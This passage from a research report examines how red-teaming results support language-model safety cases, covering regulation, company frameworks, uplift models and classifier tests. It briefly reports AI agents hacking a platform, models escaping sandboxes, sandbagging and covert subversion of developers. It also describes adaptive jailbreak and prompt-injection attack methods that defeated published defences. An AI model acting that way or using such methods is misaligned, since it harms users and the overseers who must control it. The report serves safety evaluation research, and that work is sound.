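The developer also reports the results to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the risk and at least five random samples from each evaluation. If 1% of attempts succeed, five random samples have a 95% chance of showing only failures. The developer must add any transcripts that "materially inform" the understanding of a risk. These should cover the successful attempts, but the developer decides which transcripts qualify. The AI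 Office can ask for more random samples.

A search that found no failures can also become outdated without any change to the model. Measure 7.6 requires a new report if something has materially undermined the developer's justification, such as new tools for the model, a serious incident or better evaluation methods. If researchers publish a jailbreak in March that works on similar models, a search from January that never tried it is out of date. ISO 21448 has less need for such a rule, because driving hazards such as low sun do not adapt to a car's software. The developer must also list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. These conditions resemble UL 4600's safety performance indicators, but the Code does not require them to have measurable limits.

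A developer must also update the report on its most capable models every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have stayed the same. This exemption makes more sense for evidence about what a model can do than for evidence about safeguards, because attackers keep improving while the model stays the same. After six months, the hospital developer would have to repeat its search only if it noticed a reason to.

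Independent outside evaluators who do not depend on the developer financially must normally test the model too. A developer is exempt if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then take the additional uncertainty into account. It is also exempt if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference if the developer knows it well and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable. The comparison relies on lightweight benchmarks and known differences, so a model with a new filter that has an undiscovered weakness could qualify.

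The developer itself decides whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, or sometimes up to 15 business days later. After release, the developer must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Voluntary guidance

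Other public bodies offer voluntary guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards follow the logic of a safety case. Developers first state what the safeguards must achieve, then describe them, gather evidence, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify why the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Stating the requirements first is useful because a developer that has already run its red team can choose requirements that the results happen to satisfy, much as a robotaxi developer could choose a convenient definition of "safe" under UL 4600.

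The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published drafts on managing misuse risk and on evaluation practice. The evaluation draft concerns automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software scores. Benchmarks are easier to repeat and compare than red-teaming, but because the tasks are fixed, a tester cannot rephrase a request after the model refuses it, as an attacker would.

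OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach. That standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so conforming to it shows that an organisation has orderly processes but gives little evidence of how good its red team is. ISO and IEC also have a project on red-teaming in their series on testing AI.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026).

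### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI concedes that it is hard to be as rigorous about AI models as about aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only training, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (2026), so they would not apply to the release of the hospital developer's model.

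They do require red-teaming, but of the sandbox, the closed environment in which a model trains. The aim is to find out whether the model can break out. OpenAI calls for "iteratively red-teaming these systems using checkpoints from frontier training runs". A checkpoint is a version of the model saved partway through training, so the attacker is the model under suspicion or one like it. Developers should also red-team every service that the model could reach, such as a stored copy of the internet.

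When the model itself attacks the sandbox, the attacker is about as capable as the thing the sandbox must contain, whereas human testers might be weaker. The disadvantages appear when the model finds nothing. Suppose a checkpoint from the third week of training tries 500 times to reach the internet and fails. By the sixth week the model may be able to do it, so the result supports a claim about the third week only. A checkpoint may also hold back, which the EU Code calls sandbagging. To address a related problem, OpenAI wants developers to track whether models detect that they are in a test and to set blocking thresholds.

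OpenAI's guidelines are stricter about monitoring than about red-teaming. Monitors need high recall, meaning they must catch a large share of the misaligned actions that occur, although OpenAI gives no figure. The red-teaming guideline has no equivalent requirement for attackers. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), Bu Shuqing's summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that recall applies to known types of misbehaviour, the same limit that applies to planted weaknesses.

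The rules on who checks the argument go further than UL 4600's internal assessor. According to Bu, another member of the team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, the company must activate a plan for pausing all the affected runs. A red-team finding could therefore pause training, a more definite consequence than any in the EU Code.

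All these people work for OpenAI or depend on its access, and nobody outside can enforce the guidelines. The company has at least begun to follow them. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI reports that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. The post is vaguer about oversight, stating that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations.

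The table puts the same questions to both documents.

| Question | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI's training guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Does it require red-teaming? | As one example method (Measure 3.2), but tests of safeguards must include adversarial pressure (Appendix 3.3) | Yes, of sandboxes, infrastructure and reachable services ("Technical safeguards") |
| Automated or human? | Open | Checkpoints of the model attack |
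| How much effort? | "At least 20 business days" for most methods (Appendix 3.4), matching the relevant attackers (Appendix 3.2) | "Iteratively", with no amount |
| What does an empty result support? | No rule, but a safety margin must allow for weak tests (Measure 4.1) | No rule in the red-teaming guideline |
| What does a found failure oblige? | If the risk is unacceptable, new safeguards and a new assessment (Measure 4.2) | Close the gap, and pause runs if it may invalidate the safety case ("Operational guidelines") |
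| When does evidence expire? | When something materially undermines the justification, and every six months for the most capable models if they have changed (Measure 7.6) | When a new finding may invalidate the safety case |
| Who checks? | Outside evaluators, with exemptions (Appendix 3.5), and the AI Office | A dissenting colleague, senior leaders with vetoes, auditors |

In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four independent assessors, Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo will examine four claims, including that strong evaluations and red-teaming "do not elicit subversion". Finding no subversion is useful evidence only if the testing was strong, which Apollo can check by running its own tests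 with OpenAI's models and tools. Apollo will also publish its limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

### Developers' own frameworks and the law in California

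Most large developers also publish a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. In November 2025 the current versions were Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three such policies and found that all of them set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient. The policies also called for evaluations that elicit a model's full capabilities, typically during training, before deployment and after deployment.

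When red-teaming found nothing, the result had to satisfy mainly the company's own reviewers. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the 2025 frameworks, lists these as internal councils at Google DeepMind and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reported to the leadership and a board committee. Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) gives these promises legal weight. It requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, because a promise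 to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise of 5,000 hours of red-teaming before each release.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to address both the California law and the EU Code. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might circumvent oversight. In its announcement of 28 May 2026, OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

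### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Scores range from 0% if a framework does not mention a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment, with 10% if it merely acknowledges the practice. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored three groups, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed all the scores.

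All twelve companies scored between 0 and 10% on a separate criterion, open-ended red-teaming for unknown risks. Amazon and G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, indicate that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA may test for "emerging risks". None commits to a process for finding categories of risk it has not already listed. All twelve also scored 10% or less on feeding red-team findings into their models of how harm could occur. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to do roughly that when a failing run reveals a new triggering condition.

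| Company | Overall | Risk identification (includes unknown risks) | Risk treatment (includes checking safeguards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 14% |
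| Magic | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% |

A company that adopted the best existing commitment for each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median of 18%. Copying competitors would not help with unknown risks, because none has made a substantial commitment on them.

The scores measure written promises, so a company may do far more red-teaming than it describes in its framework. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the assessors did not credit it because the practice might since have ended. Companies can also do less than they promise, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the accompanying report after promising in its framework to share evaluation results. The assessment also discloses that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. These points cast little doubt on the result for unknown risks, because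 the scores are uniformly low and readers can check the frameworks for a relevant commitment. A company that has signed the EU Code must include open-ended testing under Measure 3.2, even if it scored zero.

Some frameworks have changed since the assessment closed, so its scores for Anthropic and OpenAI describe their 2025 texts. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3 in February 2026. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is also newer than the assessment. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification, and they argue that outsiders cannot tell sensible adaptation from backsliding unless companies publish a log of changes with reasons. The EU Code requires such a log for every framework update, but the developer has to give it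 only to the AI Office unless publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

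## How do language-model safety cases argue from red-teaming results?

The hospital developer has 20,000 failed requests but no rule for what they prove, so it needs an argument that connects them to the harm it wants to rule out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skill to do the damage. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has the skill and argues that safeguards keep that skill from people who would abuse it. The hospital model can write the software, so its developer needs a control case, and most of the evidence will come from red-teaming.

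### From testers' hours to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a case of this kind for an imaginary developer. The main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards in place, adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm. The developer supports it in four steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of requests that represents what an attacker would need on the way to the harm.
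2. Red-teamers try to get answers to these requests from the protected model. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).
3. Each red-teamer's record becomes a curve that plots requests fulfilled against time spent getting round the safeguards. The developer merges the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested.
4. An "uplift model" turns the merged curve into expected harm by asking how many attackers would put in that much time.

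The main test adds time to a tester's record for each ban the system would have imposed, rather than enforcing the ban, because constant bans would leave the red team little time to look for weaknesses. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

For the last step, let $a$ be the number of attempts per year, $D$ the damage from a successful one, $f(t)$ the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ the probability of success after time $t$. The expected yearly harm is

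$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

The developer calculates $R$ for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the uplift. To get $p(t)$ for the protected assistant, the developer starts from the curve for the unprotected one and delays it. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests a day and needs extra time $E(r)$ to get $r$ requests past the safeguards, then

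$$p_{\text{protected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

The protected assistant gives the same help as the unprotected one, but later. The red team's results affect the calculation only through $E(r)$.

Suppose that 20 people a year try to shut down a hospital's network and that each success costs $50 million. Of these people, 60% give up after 20 working days, 30% after 60 and 10% after 120. Without the assistant, their chances of success are 0%, 1% and 4% respectively, so the expected loss is $7 million a year. With the unprotected assistant, each chance rises by 0.2 percentage points for every working day after the tenth, which adds $64 million to the expected annual loss. The developer will accept an uplift of at most $20 million a year.

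| What the attackers face | Uplift per year |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | $57 million |
| One attack that works on every request, which takes 5 days to find | $47 million |
| One extra day of evasion for every request, at one request a day | $15 million |

A universal jailbreak is an attack that works on nearly every request in a field. It matters so much because the attacker has to develop it only once. A single five-day delay barely slows someone who is prepared to spend 60 days, but a one-day delay on every request halves everyone's progress.

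Suppose that five testers each spend 20 working days and find nothing. Their curves stay at zero, which shows only that evasion took each of them more than 20 days. On the most pessimistic reading, each would have found a universal jailbreak on day 21. The uplift would then be about $29 million, above the $20 million limit. On this reading, each tester would have to fail for more than 31 days to bring the uplift below the limit. Hiring five more testers for the same 20 days would make it less likely that an easy jailbreak exists, but it would not extend the curve past day 20. Clymer and colleagues advise developers to extrapolate conservatively and, better still, to keep testing so that they need to extrapolate less.

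For automated red-teaming, the developer would also have to express the search as an attacker's time and money, not its own calendar time. If its software sent 20,000 requests over four weeks, an attacker with ten rented machines could send as many in three days.

### Which assumptions carry the result?

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They call some false but think developers can make all six err on the safe side.

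The safety case depends most on the claim that the testers are better than the attackers it covers, who are "novices" with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer hires contractors with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them large bonuses for success, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. It gives them no shares in the company, since a shareholder would want the model released. Testers are allowed to pick the easiest requests and use anything an attacker could find on the internet or buy on a black market. These measures make the measured time shorter than a novice's would be. For professional criminal groups, the developer would need a separate claim and probably a different red team.

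The model also treats attempts as independent and their number as fixed. A jailbreak posted on a forum violates both assumptions, because everyone who reads the post can evade the safeguards almost immediately, and the news may attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

For the hospital, the most doubtful assumption is that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and an attacker who needs one working program may need only a few. They also assume that the assistant affects risk only through the attacker's time. If it also doubled the damage from each successful attack, their risk estimate would not include the extra harm.

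Experts estimate the number of attempts and the damage, and red-teaming cannot correct those estimates. With 60 attempts a year instead of 20, every figure in the table triples. The $15 million result stays under the limit only if there are at most 26 attempts a year. Clymer and colleagues describe theirs as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Combining pessimistic estimates does not solve this problem, because a model that always predicts disaster burdens developers needlessly and leads them to ignore it.

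A developer can still use the calculation to find the number of attempts at which the uplift would reach the limit. If the uplift stays on the same side of the limit across a plausible range of attempts, the red team's result is enough to show whether the model is within the limit. If the uplift crosses the limit between 20 and 30 attempts, the developer needs better information about attackers, and more testing would not help.

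The case also includes a claim that the model behaves the same way in testing as it will in use. Clymer and colleagues consider deception unlikely here, partly because a model with bad intentions would have little reason to help novices in particular. They add that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That judgement was about the models of early 2025, and a developer would have to establish it again for a newer model.

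### Keeping the argument true after release

A release exposes the safeguards to far more people than any red team includes. The imaginary developer therefore commits to three policies. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit. It keeps the red team searching after release, with months to work and permission to buy jailbreaks that attackers might buy. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

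To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Attackers start at random times, and those partway through an attempt when the jailbreak appears continue from where they are, at the speed they would have with an unprotected model. With the example settings, the yearly risk crosses the limit about three months after the jailbreak appears, so a developer that reacts within one month stays below it. Clymer and colleagues say the one-month figure is arbitrary, and a threat that takes days instead of months would leave no time to react.

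This arrangement resembles UL 4600's safety performance indicators, since both trigger a response when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. It goes further because red-team results can show that safeguards are weakening before anyone is harmed, for example when the time needed to evade them drops from 30 days to 3.

The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the wider literature this case comes from for tending to present advanced AI systems as safe because their developers could not find problems at the point of deployment. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers reduced the chance of harm at every stage of development, and that tests such as simulated bird strikes are only some of the steps. For language models, such steps might include changing the training so that the model never becomes good at designing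 weapons.

The criticism only partly fits the misuse safety case. The developer keeps testing after release, and the case states how the developer will respond. But the case mentions refusal training only to describe what the developer did, and the argument would be the same if the model had picked up its dangerous skill through carelessness. However, finding out how many days a determined person needs to get past the filter requires someone to try, and a careful account of how the developer trained the model cannot replace that attempt.

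### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models that filter another model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trained them on examples that a model wrote from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. They were meant to stop universal jailbreaks that would help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

For the main test in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people through HackerOne, a platform that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. The team estimated from usage logs that participants worked for 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the paper's headline figure is a cautious "over 3,000 hours".

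No participant submitted a jailbreak that answered all ten questions in even half the detail of an unrestricted model. When the team required similar detail, none got beyond six questions. The search therefore found harmful answers but no universal jailbreak. One report at first looked like a success because a flaw in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the output filter flagged the response. A user would still have received that text, so a safety case should count this as a failure of the safeguard that the developer then has to repair.

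This is strong evidence about the prototype, which refused far more harmless requests than a commercial product could. Anthropic then trained more practical classifiers, which raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. In automated tests using attacks that were not in the training data, the model refused over 95% of the attacks with these classifiers and 14% without them. The thousands of hours of human testing are not direct evidence about the practical version, because they tested different software. UL 4600 lists taking credit for such tests as a pitfall.

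The total of 4,720 hours is also little evidence of how long any one person tried. The average is about 12 hours for each of the 405 people, but some of those invited may have done nothing and others may have worked for weeks. An uplift model needs each person's own curve.

A year later, Anthropic reported that the same type of system had failed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further red-teaming with eight questions, and counts a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack answers more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The older design checked questions and answers separately, so an answer could look harmless to a filter that had not seen the question. A new "exchange" filter reads the answer together with the question. A two-stage version saves computation by sending only suspicious conversations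 to the larger filter.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | None in the bounty programme |

The failures of the older design refute the broader claim a reader might have taken from the 2025 test, that filters of this type stop universal jailbreaks. They do not strictly contradict the 2025 result itself, because the newer tests set the filters to refuse only about 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations, which made them less strict than the prototype.

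The lower vulnerability rates may also be partly due to chance. If the exchange filter were no better than the older design, 226,000 queries would produce two vulnerabilities or fewer about one time in five. If the two-stage filter were no better, it would produce five or fewer about one time in 20. Both calculations assume that queries are independent, but a tester who is close to a success sends many similar ones.

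Like the search's hit rate at the pedestrian crossing, the vulnerability rate per thousand queries doesn't measure how often failures occur in use. The time the red team needs to find a universal jailbreak is more useful. If the hospital developer's red team found one after 27 working hours, the uplift in the earlier example would be about $50 million. If it took 100 hours, the uplift would be $35 million. A filter that holds for 100 hours is clearly better but still fails the $20 million limit, because people willing to spend months can spend two and a half weeks finding a jailbreak.

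These figures are based on the pessimistic assumption that a jailbroken model helps as much as an unprotected one. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions under two attacks that disguise requests and answers. It got 74.2% right without the attacks, but 49% and 32.3% with them. An attacker who cannot check the answers would have to cope with many wrong ones. This is weak reassurance, though, because the two attacks reduced accuracy by very different amounts, and someone may find one that barely reduces it.

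The two-stage filter is a rare case in which a bounty programme's result could be checked. The programme found no universal jailbreak, but expert red-teamers working outside it then found several, using automated tools and considerable effort. A developer who had relied on the programme's result to claim that no universal jailbreak existed would have been wrong.

Anthropic's final version in that work combines the filters with a check of the model's internal activity that takes little compute. It flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and in over 1,700 hours no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all eight questions. If testers find such jailbreaks at a constant rate, this result shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 570 hours. At a rate just below that limit, users of a released model would find about 100 universal jailbreaks in 57,000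 combined hours, and sharing just one would let others bypass the safeguards too.

### When the test does not adapt

Developers of safeguards often report attack success rates near zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, examined 12 published defences, most of which had reported such rates. Some try to stop jailbreaks, and others try to stop prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. The paper's new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

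The original evaluations had mostly used a fixed list of attacks that worked on older models, or a standard attack algorithm with little computing power. Neither adapts to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead ran a loop that writes candidate attacks, scores the model's responses and uses the scores to write better candidates. They built versions that use the model's gradients, reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm. More than 500 people also refined attacks in a similar way in an online competition. For each defence, the team chose the attack it thought most likely to work.

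Two defences against prompt injection show how large the difference can be. One marks which text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's task after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1%. The evolving search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences, and the human participants produced 265 successful attacks on the first and 178 on the second. Against a jailbreak defence that adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient method 96%.

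In the terms used for driving, the fixed attacks had very little power to find the defences' weaknesses, so the near-zero success rates in the developers' papers looked favourable but were almost no evidence that the defences worked.

The study is limited as evidence because the defences it tested were mostly research proposals, some little more than an extra sentence in the prompt, whereas companies usually combine several safeguards. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers generous computing power because they were testing whether a defence can fail, not how hard it is to break. Their success rates can therefore be used to refute claims of robustness, but not in an uplift model, which needs to include the effort an attack takes. The success rate could be 95% for both a defence that takes a day of computing on a rented cluster to break and one that a beginner can break in ten minutes.

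### Automated attacks on released models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, repeats this comparison on deployed models. Franco used only software to attack three of Anthropic's models, trying to get them to answer 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to cybersecurity. An open model without refusal training wrote the attacks. Five judge models from five companies examined every apparent success, and an attack counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of them rated the answer as harmful.

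| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, which develops promising prompts and drops others | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording, without feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

A developer that tested Fable 5 only with fixed disguises would have made almost 47,000 attempts and reported a success rate of 0.04%. Tree search on the same requests succeeded more than 100 times as often. The number of attempts made the fixed-disguise test look more thorough, even though it was worse at finding successful attacks.

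A model's average failure rate over all requests can differ widely from its rate on the requests a safety claim covers. Tree-search and rewording attacks together succeeded in 5.8% of attempts against Opus 4.8, but in 26.7% of attempts involving phishing and ransomware, the category closest to the hospital's problem. Fable 5.1 had no confirmed failures in that category, although its overall failure rate of 8.2% was the highest of the three models. A safety case about attacks on hospitals should cite the results for that kind of request, even if there are few of them.

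The rates also depend on how many judges must confirm an answer. If one vote were enough, Fable 5's combined rate would be 4.5%. With four votes it is 2.7%, and with all five it is 0.8%. One judge confirmed only 20% of the answers it saw, while the others confirmed between 58% and 67%, so requiring unanimity mostly measures the strictest judge's opinion. Opus 4.8 looks worse than Fable 5.1 when one vote is enough, but better when three or more are required. A developer should therefore choose the rule before it sees the results, much as a car manufacturer has to decide what counts as one false braking event.

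Fable 5's advantage under tree search comes largely from answering less often. It responded to 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that drew a response, tree search succeeded about equally often against Fable 5 (9.7%) and Opus 4.8 (10.1%). Franco warns that a model that refuses more can score better without being harder to break when it does respond. This matters for understanding the model, but for a safety case about harm, the lower overall rate is the relevant one as long as the released version keeps refusing as often, because an unanswered request does no damage.

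Red-teaming results for one model version may not hold for the next. Fable 5 resisted persuasive rewording almost completely, but Fable 5.1, the newest model, failed 18 times as often. Child-safety failures under tree search fell by about half. The comparison is flawed because Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1 and has not rerun Fable 5 with it. He considers the direction of the change solid but its size uncertain. Either way, the developer would need new tests for the new version.

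Successes usually came in the first or second round of refinement, and further rounds added little. This result describes these algorithms, which quickly run out of easy successes. It does not show that determined attackers gain little from persistence, since a person may change approach after two failures.

The measured rates are probably too low for the models themselves, because the judges saw only answers that the attacking software had already flagged. They are probably too high for the products, because the study left out the filters and monitoring that a company adds around a model. The list of requests has no separate category for the kind of weapons that Anthropic's classifiers target, so the study neither confirms nor refutes the results for those classifiers. But it refutes any claim that these models' safety training alone stops automated attacks.

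### Estimating outputs that no test has produced

A developer may still want to know how often a model will give a dangerous answer across billions of requests. If no test has produced one, the developer has to estimate the rate by some method other than counting dangerous answers.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) made an early attempt to estimate how often a model would produce a particular token, given an input of random tokens from a known distribution. They used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They estimated the true probabilities from 4.3 billion random samples, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs, so few that random sampling was unlikely to produce the token even once.

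Importance sampling gave the best estimates. It favours inputs likely to produce the token, then corrects for that choice. Any red-teaming method can choose the inputs if engineers can calculate the weights for the correction. Importance sampling fails when the search finds no input that produces the token, so Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't search for one. The better of these records the model's internal activity just before its output and splits it into two parts that it treats as independent. Combining every observed first part with every observed second part turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token.

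This approach, activation extrapolation, was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain random sampling. It interests safety researchers because it would still have data if a search found no failures. But it was far from practical use. A single token is easy to block with a filter, whereas a dangerous answer can take many forms, and nobody knows the exact distribution of requests real users send.

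*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) studies full-sized models. A model can refuse the same request 9,999 times and give a dangerous answer once. The share of answers that show a given behaviour is the request's elicitation probability, $p$. A request with $p=0.0001$ will almost certainly look safe if tested once, but the developer can still measure $p$. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, the developer can calculate its probability directly from the model without generating thousands of answers.

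The highest elicitation probability in a test set rises in a regular way as the set grows. The team converts each request's probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. The team fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. This is a form of extreme-value analysis that uses elicitation probabilities in place of near-misses on the road. In practice, $-\ln p$ for the request with the highest probability shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

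Suppose that the worst of 100 requests has a probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The factor is then two thirds, and the forecast continues like this:

| Number of requests | Probability for the worst request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

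The developer has seen no dangerous answer, but under the forecast, a user who happens on the worst of 100,000 requests and sends it 60 times can expect one. Risk can also accumulate across many requests that are each unlikely to produce a dangerous answer. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63%.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances, then predicted the worst of up to 90,000 requests from samples of 100 to 1,000. Across all settings, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within that range 86% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so the misses must have been large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72%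 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

The team also ran a more realistic version that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, not just one fixed sentence. The forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether some request would elicit the information more than half the time. Forecasts also worked for misaligned choices, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of developer instructions. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it acts freely.

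For a safety case, this is better evidence than a count of zero because it can show that a model came close to failing. A developer could also use it as an indicator after release and restrict the model when the worst probability approaches a limit. The developer would need to leave a generous margin because a third of the forecasts are too low.

The method assumes that requests in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their requests in response to refusals, as the attackers who defeated the 12 defences did. If the hospital developer used 1,000 requests written by its own software to forecast the worst of a million, the forecast would cover a million requests from that software but not a different kind of request from a person.

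A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), reduces the number of samples needed by using importance sampling with deliberately unsafe versions of a model, which produce harmful answers more often. With 500 samples, it estimates probabilities of about one in 10,000 for a given request, whereas ordinary sampling would usually produce no harmful answer. These estimates could replace the thousands of repetitions that the forecasts otherwise need for realistic answers.

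*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses rare-event estimation to measure how likely ten open models and two frontier models are to give answers that consume extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimated probabilities differ substantially between models and between prompt distributions. For harm by ordinary users, a developer can take the distribution from past conversations and update it as use changes. For attackers, the developer has to choose a distribution, and the probability it reports will depend on that choice.

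## What guidance do language-model safety cases lack?

The hospital developer can include several kinds of red-teaming evidence in its safety case, such as an attack success rate or the time testers needed to get past the filter. No public guidance specifies how good this evidence must be to support a claim. The driving standards partly address that question, and "thin" in the table marks the points on which they too offer little.

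| Item | Driving standards | Language-model guidance | Missing for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
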